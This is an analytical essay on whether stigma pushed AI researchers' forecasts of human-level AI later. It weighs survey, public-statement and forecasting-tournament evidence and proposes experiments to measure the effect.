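Stigma would have to drive out many of the people who expect HLMI early to change the average forecast much. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 300 expect HLMI in 2035 and 700 expect it in 2065, so the average is 2056. If half of the early group leaves, the average moves to about 2060. Moving it by seven years, to 2063, would require five out of six people in the early group to leave. The exact figures depend on the invented dates, but people would probably have commented on departures on that scale.

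Stigma could have skewed the results more through non-response, because about four in five of the people contacted in 2016 did not answer, and their opinions are unknown. But fear of a penalty seems unlikely to stop someone from filling in a confidential form. A person who expects AGI soon and cannot say so at work might be especially willing to answer.

Researchers may also leave for reasons unrelated to stigma. Someone who expects AGI within fifteen years has a reason to join the company most likely to build it, or an organisation that works on its risks. Either move could take her out of a sample of conference authors.

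Departures would also be slow to reverse. If AGI suddenly became a respectable subject, people who had ignored the last survey could answer the next one, but people who had left the field years earlier would not be back at the conferences by then.

### An adopted norm

Stigma affects forecasts most thoroughly when people no longer notice it. Suppose a student hears for years that only cranks and salesmen talk about AGI arriving soon, and so never works out an early date herself. When asked for a forecast, she gives a date that sounds sensible, and she believes it rather than hiding an earlier estimate.

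Forecasts shaded by one generation can become the sincere beliefs of the next. In the illustrative model, teachers whose real forecast was 2035 reported 2043. Their students might take 2043 for an honest forecast and adopt it. If the students then face the same penalty and the same respectable date of 2060, they report about 2049. That is further from the teachers' real forecast, even though the students shade by less than their teachers did.

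Anonymity does not change sincere beliefs. The norm loses its influence when people have a reason to examine the question, such as a reward for accuracy or a new system they cannot ignore. It should also have less influence on forecasters from outside the field, unless they take their dates from the experts.

This is the hardest of the four routes to test, because an unexamined belief looks much the same whatever caused it. Researchers may have ignored AGI forecasts because the subject embarrassed them, because they were busy, or because they distrust long abstract arguments about things nobody has built. One participant in an online debate about AI risk thought the last of these was the main reason. On this view, most machine-learning researchers have no settled probability of an AI catastrophe in mind, and the number they write on a survey means very little. If the same is true of timelines,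 they have no private date that stigma could lead them to misreport. A laboratory scientist with little patience for speculation would ignore AGI forecasts even in a field without stigma.

### A parallel in climate science

Climate scientists have tended to lean towards less dramatic forecasts. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with what happened. They concluded that scientists had under-predicted at least some of the key features of global warming, particularly in the physical-science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and had over-predicted less often, although critics accused them of alarmism. They suggest that one possible cause is the norms of science, such as restraint, scepticism, dispassion and moderation. A scientist trained in these norms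 may require more evidence to accept a dramatic result than a mild one, and so lean towards the mild one without misreporting what she thinks.

The parallel with climate science makes an adopted norm among AI researchers more plausible, but it has several weaknesses. Comparing projections with outcomes shows error but not necessarily bias. Panels write the intergovernmental reports knowing that hostile readers will search them for exaggeration, whereas an ESPAI respondent answers alone and in confidence. Dramatic forecasts are nearly always unwelcome in climate science, but an early date for AGI delights investors even though it frightens some people. Finally, a habit of avoiding dramatic forecasts does not fit the 2016 panel's excessive optimism about games and robotics.

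### Pressure towards early dates

Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that the incentives mainly favour early dates. The leader of an expensive project has to claim that it is worth the money, and an AI project is worth more if AI can arrive soon. Her recent example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. It received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, although many people considered it a failure by 2013. She also described Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government launched in 1982 to build AI and funded with about $400 million. Rivals' fear of falling behind can justify more spending. Taylor noted a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

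Her examples show that bold promises can attract money, but the people who made them stood to receive it. Few of the conference authors in the ESPAI sample were trying to raise a billion euros, and answers to a confidential survey would have done little to help them. The executives' answers do at least show that early dates carried no general stigma in business. If a penalty existed, it applied among academics, and many of the respondents probably had ties to both academia and business.

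Critics replied that one could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. Some older researchers had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and feared another round of hype would end the same way. Another critic observed that researchers can claim most of the benefits by saying that AGI is far off but narrow applications will be profound, which makes their work sound important and avoids the awkward questions. In the discussion, Taylor accepted that there is also a distortion in favour of mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, and that the analysis should include it alongside the others.

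The wish to protect funding can push forecasts either way. Someone applying for a grant this year gains from an early date, while someone worried about the field's budget in ten years gains from a late one. Selection can also favor early dates, since optimists have more reason to take up AI. Nobody has estimated the net effect of these pressures, which could be to make forecasts earlier.

### Whether the disapproval was reasonable

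A defender of the field could accept that researchers frowned on early dates but deny that this biased their forecasts. Early predictions had failed before, so anyone who heard another one in 2016 had grounds for doubt. In the example from Ottaviani and Sørensen, the forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, but her honest forecast is 2045 because she gives proper weight to what everyone else expects. That fifteen-year difference is sound reasoning, and only the further shift of about seven years, to about 2052, is shading. If the disapproval of early dates only reminded people of the field's record, it may have improved their forecasts.

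The record of failed forecasts is less informative than it looks, though, because until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts of early dates can have failed. A 1970 prediction that it would come by 1985 was plainly wrong by 1986, while a prediction of 2070 cannot yet be judged. The list of failures would look the same even if the late forecasts were going to miss by more. The early failures do show that researchers had underestimated the difficulty of the problem, but they do not show that late forecasts are more reliable.

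People who doubt a claim can change their minds when better evidence appears, but if those who make the claim fear a penalty, they may never present that evidence. Sceptics of AI have been penalised too. In 1965, when many in the field thought that human-level AI was close, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of his day, and by Taylor's account AI researchers then shunned him.

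### What each route predicts

The table shows what we would expect if each route operated alone. It assumes that the penalty applies to claims about human-level AI but not to narrower forecasts. "Late" means later than the available evidence supported. AGI became an ordinary topic at the same time as much stronger language models appeared, so earlier dates after 2022 are consistent with every row. How quickly forecasters changed their dates, and which forecasters did so, is therefore more informative than the change itself.

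| Route | Anonymous surveys | Outside forecasters | Narrow benchmark questions | After AGI talk became ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shading | Earlier dates than the same people give in public | Earlier dates than AI researchers give on the same evidence | No general lateness | A quick move to earlier dates, even among people who saw nothing new |
| Withheld arguments | The same late dates as in public | Late as well, if they rely on the published case | Late only where the missing evidence bears on the benchmark | A move once the arguments are in print, among outsiders as well as researchers |
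| Selection | Late, because anonymity does not bring back people who left | Earlier dates, unless the same people are missing | Late, if those who left also expected faster narrow progress | A slow move as the field's membership changes, or a quicker one if people had only been ignoring the survey |
| Adopted norm | The same late dates as in public | Earlier dates, unless they defer to AI researchers | No general lateness | A move when people first examine the question, perhaps well after it becomes respectable |
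| No penalty | The same dates as in public | Similar dates on the same evidence | Errors wherever researchers misjudged the technology | A move only as far as new evidence justifies |

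## Anonymous answers compared with public statements

Shading is the easiest of the four routes to test. If researchers give late dates in public to protect their standing, they should give earlier ones anonymously. In the available comparison, AI Impacts found the opposite pattern, with median dates for human-level AI roughly a decade later in surveys than in voluntary public statements.

### Surveys and voluntary statements

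AI Impacts compared several surveys with public predictions by similar groups of people, taken from a collection compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The dates forecast in the surveys were between zero and two decades later than those in the public predictions. AI Impacts calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and did not try to control for most variables, so the two sets of people may have differed in seniority, field, or what they meant by human-level AI. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts it at less than a decade.

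Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had made a similar comparison and also found later dates in surveys. AI Impacts gives their result little weight because all their survey answers dated from 1973, while most of the public statements came from recent decades. It adds that the very old predictions in the collection were, if anything, more optimistic than the newer ones. Comparing the survey answers with public statements from the same period would therefore have widened the gap, although very few of those statements survive.

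These results would be strong evidence against shading if the same people had answered in both settings. But publishing a prediction is voluntary, and a researcher who fears ridicule can say nothing. Public predictions therefore come mostly from people who don't mind the stigma or who benefit from an early date.

AI Impacts gives several other reasons to expect early predictions to reach the public more often. People tend to state beliefs they think others do not share, so someone with an unusual date has more reason to publish it. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is also likely to worry about it more than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably prefer alarming books, too.

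Some of the effect comes from record-keeping. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would, by 2029, pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The MIRI collection lists the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil, who said yes, but has no entry for Kapor, who said no. AI Impacts has tried to remove such cases. A subtler version of the problem is harder to correct. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it.

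Public forecasts can therefore be early even if there is a penalty for publishing early dates. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 researchers expect human-level AI in 2030 and 60 expect it in 2060. If all 100 answered a survey honestly, their average would be 2048. With no penalty, 20 of the early group and 5 of the late group publish their dates, and the public average is 2036. If a penalty deters half of those 20 from publishing, the public average moves to 2040, four years later than without the penalty but still eight years earlier than the survey average. The penalty would have to deter about 17 of the 20 for the public average to be as late as the survey's.

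In general, the gap between the two averages is

$$G = P - S,$$

where $P$ is the number of years by which the urge to publicise surprising views makes public dates earlier, and $S$ is the number of years by which a penalty makes them later. In the example, $P$ is 12 and $S$ is 4, so $G$ is 8. AI Impacts treats the observed gap as a measure of $P$ alone, because it knew of no other reason for surveys and statements to differ. A penalty would be another reason, and the true value of $P$ would then be larger than the gap. The comparison rules out a penalty strong enough to outweigh the rewards of making an early prediction, but a weaker one could have been present throughout.

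### Researchers who work on AGI

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that, in the same collection, the median date from people working specifically on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field, although that comparison uses small and ambiguous samples. The expert samples are also small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

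AI Impacts thinks optimism probably explains much of the difference. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. It concludes that experts' predictions are probably too early, perhaps by decades, whereas the stigma claim implies they are too late. It also concedes that AGI researchers might know more about the question, and that wishful thinking could produce the same pattern.

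Stigma could also explain why AGI researchers gave dates two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. Anyone who chose to work on AGI when it was unfashionable had already accepted the loss of standing, and an early date would hardly have shocked their closest colleagues. Other AI researchers risked more by giving one. But AGI researchers would also give earlier dates if optimists were more likely to enter the field or if they knew more about the subject, so the difference alone can't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether the difference shrinks when both groups answer confidentially. If the other researchers had been hiding early dates, their answers should move towards those of the AGI researchers.

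### What the surveys promised

Respondents to the ESPAI had good reason to think that their colleagues would not see their answers. The welcome page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* promised to keep responses confidential. In 2022, AI Impacts told respondents that it would publish their answers anonymously in a dataset and that Katja Grace would control the data. These promises concerned what would become public, so respondents still had to trust the organisers. But few people would expect Grace, whose project studies AI timelines, to think less of them for giving an early date.

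The organisers also tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, and did not mention risk. This hid the questions about human extinction better than those about timelines. The phrase suggests forecasting, and the invitation linked to earlier surveys, including the 2016 paper, whose abstract is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. A researcher who found such forecasts embarrassing could have guessed that the survey would ask for them.

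The survey organisers paid participants, which attracts people who have no message to promote, unlike most people who volunteer a public prediction. In 2023, AI Impacts let participants choose between a gift card, a prepaid card and a donation to charity.

The surveys provide limited evidence of how opinions affected participation. About 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any, according to AI Impacts, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. In 2022 the organisers sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of MIRI, Oxford University and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to humanity's future. All the combinations drew similar response rates of 8–9% before reminders. If association with talk of imminent AGI had put many researchers off, MIRI's logo should have lowered the response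 rate. Grace warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

In 2024 the organisers also gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why. Only twelve did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them mentioned expected effects of such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". A person can object to the survey on those grounds without fearing being seen to answer it.

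AI Impacts found one pattern of non-response that probably made the 2023 date slightly too late, though the pattern is not evidence of stigma. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others.

Confidentiality removes most of the motive for shading, but it does not affect withheld arguments or adopted norms. The vague invitation and the payment reduce the fourth route, selection, but only the part that comes from people ignoring the survey.

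The 2016 and 2022 survey respondents answered confidentially, and they put HLMI around 2060. Shading can explain that date only if respondents kept giving later dates than they believed when they had little to gain from it. A stigma explanation of the survey results therefore has to rely mainly on slower effects, in which stigma changed what researchers knew or believed.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

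Pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers believe, could have kept publicly acceptable forecasts late. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), a survey conducted six months before ChatGPT's release, offers a partial check. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, gave their opinions on 32 disputed statements and then guessed what share of the field would agree.

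Michael and colleagues were motivated by a similar concern, that a junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important if she believes the community does not value it. They promised anonymity, and 480 people completed the survey in May and June 2022. The results cover the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that condition. Respondents made their guesses by choosing one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and the averages below treat each guess as the middle of its band. The shares in agreement leave out people who did not take a side.

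| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
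| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The average guess about colleagues' views on the two statements about AGI was almost exactly right. If most people in the field had privately taken AGI seriously but believed that their colleagues dismissed it, the average guess would have been far too low.

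Respondents to the survey misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, and this error counts against the stigma claim. Many arguments for early AGI assume that existing methods will keep improving with more data and computing power. Respondents thought nearly half their colleagues accepted a strong version of this idea, but only about one in six did. Someone who wanted to fit in with what she thought the field believed would have exaggerated her faith in scaling, which should make her forecast dates earlier.

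The answers on revolutionary change seem to support the stigma claim better. Respondents underestimated their colleagues' agreement by 16 points, as they would if people were reluctant to voice that view. But they also underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues thought NLP had done the world good, an opinion people have little reason to hide. Michael and colleagues note that unsure people may guess close to 50% on every question, and so underestimate support for very popular views.

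The survey could probably have detected a taboo. Two-thirds of respondents thought most NLP research was of dubious value, but they guessed that fewer than half their colleagues would say so. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less willing to speak in public, or that people may think the critics they hear are unrepresentative. The statements about AGI show no such gap.

This is evidence against widespread pluralistic ignorance about AGI in mid-2022, but it has several limits. The organisers did not ask respondents for a date, and a person can think AGI deserves attention without expecting it soon. They also deliberately left AGI undefined, so respondents may have been agreeing to different things. More than three-quarters of respondents used Twitter, where such disputes are unusually visible, and Americans were over-represented. Michael and colleagues treat the answers as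 something between sincere belief and "signaling behavior". By 2022, large language models had also made AGI a common topic in NLP, so the figures are weak evidence of what researchers assumed in 2016.

Researchers could also guess their colleagues' views accurately and still face a penalty for speaking openly. If 42% of the field thinks AGI should not be a priority, a young researcher may know that she is in the majority and still worry that her grant reviewer is among the 42%. The figures do weaken the idea that everyone kept quiet because they thought they were alone.

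### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In December 2025, people who had been close to the AI risk debate argued over whether late dates had come from the institution that funded much of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, accused Open Philanthropy of holding badly reasoned views on timelines, letting them control its funding, and promoting them at the expense of sounder ones. His main example was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that her report was representative of the views they would use to decide whether to fund MIRI.

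If his account is right, organisations that wanted money had a reason to base their arguments on late dates whether or not they believed them. That would be a funding penalty imposed by people who took AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky also said that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays challenging its views, all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. He is not a neutral witness, since MIRI was seeking grants from the foundation. The judges may also have preferred the winning essays because they were better argued.

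People familiar with Open Philanthropy's work disputed most of this. One said that the foundation's decisions depended heavily on whether a grant would be useful if AI came within 30 years, and that many staff expected it within that time. This person also had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at early or especially dangerous scenarios. Yudkowsky had said in advance that tolerance of dissent inside the foundation would not answer his charge, and that he wanted to see dissenters controlling money. The reply addresses that demand, but it is one person's recollection, given without a breakdown of grants.

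Another exchange concerned a later report, connected with Open Philanthropy, that modelled how growth in computing power could speed up AI progress and pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's. Someone who had worked on the model said that its basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since December 2021, and that its author had spent the next year adding features, collecting comments and checking the results. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, so outsiders could not tell from the timing alone whether this ordinary work had delayed it or the foundation had waited until early dates were respectable.

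Participants also described early dates that had circulated in private. One had run an exercise in 2017 in which members of FHI drew curves of their probability of AGI over time, without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034. The year before, the ESPAI respondents had given 2061, which is 27 years later. Another participant recalled that people around Open Philanthropy, including close advisers, commonly expected AGI within 10 to 20 years. This participant had the impression that their dates were generally earlier than the one in Cotra's report.

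This is the closest match to the pattern that shading predicts, with early dates in private and a later one in the best-known publication, but it doesn't show shading because the dates come from different people. Cotra's 2050 was her own median, and nobody has shown that she privately expected an earlier date. She also set a demanding standard, defining transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Eight people at an institute devoted to existential risk are also a poor guide to the field, because anyone who expected AGI in 2079 had less reason to work there.

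The clearest account of deliberate silence involves a motive other than fear of stigma. One participant remembered a 2018 talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They worried that if they spoke openly, others would learn that AI was important and join in without also learning that it was dangerous. By this account, they kept quiet because they expected to be believed, rather than because they feared ridicule.

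Whether people kept quiet about short timelines out of shame or to avoid alerting companies to AI's importance, the effect on everyone else's forecasts could be much the same. The silence would also have ended at about the same time for either reason, because after ChatGPT there was little point in hiding AI's importance from companies already competing to build it. So a sudden increase in public talk of short timelines after 2022 does not show that people had been ashamed to mention them.

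The published model also allowed early dates. A participant who favoured short timelines recalled replacing the assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people choose the date first and adjust the assumptions to fit. The participant denied doing so himself but agreed that the tendency is common. If Yudkowsky is right, forecasters' sense of which dates are respectable could affect their forecasts through dozens of small technical choices, and they might never notice.

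### Experiments that could measure shading

All the comparisons so far are between different people, who may hold different private beliefs. An experiment could remove that problem by telling half the researchers, chosen at random, that their names will be published with their answers, and promising the rest anonymity. Private beliefs should then be about the same in both groups, so if the named group gave a later average date, the difference would measure the effect of being identified.

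The experiment would not need to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ years at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual dates. If $\sigma$ were 30 years, which is only an assumption, detecting a five-year effect would take about 565 people per group. An eight-year effect, the size of the shading in the illustrative model with a respectable date of 2060, would take about 220. The 2023 ESPAI had enough respondents for either, and its organisers already assign different wordings at random. Real answers include some very distant dates, so the analysts would probably have to compare medians or logarithms instead of plain averages.

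Refusals are a bigger difficulty. If researchers with early dates decline to answer under their own names, the named group's average will be later even if nobody in it gives a later date than they believe. The organisers could limit this by recruiting everyone in the same way and only then telling them whether their answers will be named. They should also report how many people withdrew from each group after being told, since a higher rate in the named group would itself be evidence of a penalty. The few researchers who already have a public date might repeat it out of habit even when anonymous, which would hide an effect.

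A list experiment protects respondents even from the organisers. One group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many of them are true, without saying which. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I think HLMI is more likely than not within 15 years." The estimated share of people who hold the sensitive view is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y}_{\text{longer list}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{shorter list}},$$

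the difference between the two average counts. If the averages are 2.4 and 2.1, about 30% hold it. If only 20% of a third group say so when asked directly, about one person in three who holds the view is hiding it.

As *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains, the method assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that they report the total truthfully. It also fails to protect anyone to whom every statement applies, because a full count reveals that the sensitive one does too. Researchers therefore have to choose the harmless statements carefully, ideally so that hardly anyone agrees with all of them.

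This protection makes the estimates less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, two groups of 1,000 people each give an estimate with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. An estimate of 30% would then have a range of 21% to 39%, and a ten-point difference from the direct answers would be only just detectable. Each list also tests only one cut-off, such as 15 years, so estimating a whole distribution of dates would take several lists and many more people.

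*Hidden Topics* uses list experiments to study what language models will reveal about sensitive subjects. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, which avoids the problem of small samples. Published list experiments on AI researchers' own timelines are hard to find, as are experiments that randomly assign researchers to answer by name or anonymously. Running either now would measure today's penalty for predicting AGI soon. Because such predictions are now common, a null result would not show that researchers spoke freely in 2016. Neither method would detect a norm that researchers had come to accept themselves.

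## Forecasters, questions and periods with less at stake

Without such experiments, the next best evidence comes from situations where the penalty should have been weak. Professional forecasters have little standing in AI research to lose, predicting a test score is less embarrassing than predicting AGI, and after ChatGPT people could talk about AGI at work without sounding eccentric. If the penalty was the main reason for late dates, forecasts should have been noticeably better in all these situations, but they mostly still underestimated AI progress.

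### Paid forecasters in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which most people would score below 50%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests robustness, meaning whether a system can still recognise small pictures after someone has altered them to fool it. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can tell what people are doing in short videos.

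Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster earns most, on average, by stating the probability she believes. The Brier score is one example. If she believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$, her expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

She cannot change the first term, $p(1-p)$, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. Under a rule like this, shading a forecast costs money, and these forecasters had little to gain among AI researchers by doing it.

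| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat above the forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat below the forecast |

When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double by the following June and to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. The best score passed 50% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. A research team happened to publish the result that day, and if it had waited until July, the forecasts would have seemed much more accurate.

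The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' combined distribution, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Hypermind's software contributed to the overconfidence by limiting how much uncertainty people could express. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, gave a 40% chance that without this limit the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

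Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety forecast the score for 2026, using software without the limit. AI reached 50.3% in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Samotsvety had therefore given AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring higher than that in 2026.

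The Hypermind participants may not have been the best forecasters available. Steinhardt later said that they seemed weak on AI questions or had not tried hard enough. He added that some very good forecasters he had used as a check, who specialised in AI, were surprised too. Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed public scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Someone willing to publish that is unlikely to have lowered a MATH forecast for fear of ridicule.

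Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the paid forecasters. He himself had thought their forecasts for the MATH benchmark were too aggressive, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But he had no recorded forecasts from researchers to check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reports that forecasters again predicted too little progress in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, and that experts predicted even less.

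If researchers really were further off than the paid forecasters, that lends the stigma claim some support, because researchers had more reputation to lose. But the person who called the benchmark pointless was giving an opinion about mathematics problems, and it sounds like a sincere misjudgement.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and outside superforecasters, who forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

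By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned progress on AI tests. Besides MATH and MMLU, these covered QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, at which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

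| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. The experts did better, but both groups did much worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Four questions are too few to measure skill, especially as the same improvements in language models helped with all of them.

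Superforecasters risked less than AI specialists by predicting rapid progress in AI, but they gave it less than half the probability that the specialists did. If stigma had led the specialists to shade their forecasts toward late dates, theirs would be the lower probability.

Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

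In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, but this brought them closer to the truth only in AI. Perhaps people who choose a field tend to be hopeful about it, as AI Impacts argued about AGI researchers. If so, the AI experts' smaller error is weak evidence that they knew more. These figures also show little sign that AI experts were especially reluctant to predict progress, since they leaned the same way as the hydrogen experts.

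### Whether outsiders were deferring to experts

Defenders of the stigma claim can reply that outside forecasters were not independent of the specialists. If specialists withheld their arguments for early dates, superforecasters who relied on the published literature would have forecast late dates too.

This account would explain why the superforecasters were further off, since the experts knew the unpublished arguments when they answered and the superforecasters did not. The gap between the groups therefore counts against shading much more than against withheld arguments.

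The tournament's design makes this reply less convincing. Participants went through four stages of discussion over several months, and the organisers rewarded written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. An expert with a good unpublished argument for rapid progress therefore had people to share it with and a reason to do so. Some may still have held back, particularly if the argument depended on a company's secrets. But the superforecasters could draw on more than the published literature, and at the end they still gave the observed results a much lower probability than the experts did.

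Withheld arguments also explain only part of the error. Even if the whole difference between 9.7% and 24.6% arose because experts knew something that superforecasters did not, the experts still gave the Mathematical Olympiad result less than one chance in eleven. Withholding arguments from outsiders cannot have caused that low estimate, because the experts presumably took account of everything they knew.

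The defender could go further and say that the experts had kept their arguments from one another, so that each saw only part of the case. This is possible for AGI, where the case for an early date combines evidence from many areas, but less plausible for a benchmark. The MATH problems, the best scores on them and the results on older tests were all public. On LAMBADA, which asks a system to supply the missing last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A forecaster who looked up such cases in 2021 would have had reason to allow for a sudden jump, whatever AI researchers were saying about AGI.

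It is also unclear whether deferring to public statements would have made outsiders' forecasts late. In the collection that AI Impacts studied, public predictions of human-level AI were earlier than survey answers. Outsiders who took their dates from the most prominent statements would therefore have forecast human-level AI too early by comparison with the surveys. Outsiders' forecasts would have been late only if they gave more weight to the field's general tone than to the people who named dates.

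Specialists seem to have made larger errors than outsiders in Steinhardt's contests, but outsiders made the larger errors in the XPT. The XPT deserves more weight because both groups recorded their forecasts on the same questions beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts. This could be because non-experts copied experts, or because the two groups guessed separately with equally little evidence.

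### Benchmark scores and AGI dates

Benchmark questions had less at stake than questions about AGI. Forecasters could predict that AI would score 50% on MATH in 2022 without taking a view on AGI, superintelligence or the end of the world, and they were unlikely to lose a grant for it. The benchmark forecasts still underestimated progress, as several of the ESPAI milestone forecasts had, so something other than a penalty for talking about AGI contributed to the error.

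How much it contributed to the HLMI dates is a separate question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Someone could also misjudge how AI will score on an exam next year and still be right that AGI is decades away, for example because she thinks exam scores have little to do with AGI.

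One XPT question brings the two kinds of forecast together. It asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If stigma held experts back mainly on AGI, they should have been closer to the superforecasters on this question than on the benchmarks. With probabilities this small, odds are a better measure of the distance than percentage points. Write $p_e$ for the experts' probability and $p_s$ for the superforecasters':

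$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_e/(1-p_e)}{p_s/(1-p_s)}.$$

For the average of the four AI results, the ratio is about 3. For the AGI question it is nearly 10, and rounding in the 1% figure could bring it down only to about 6.5. So the experts moved further away from the superforecasters when the question was about AGI. (In percentage points their lead fell from 15 to 8, but that mostly reflects how unlikely both groups thought the event was.)

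This is only one question, and its answer depends on one man's opinion. Experts who spent months on a tournament about threats to humanity may also have been unusually willing to take AGI seriously. But the result does at least show that one group of specialists gave early AGI a higher probability than outsiders did, before ChatGPT made the subject ordinary.

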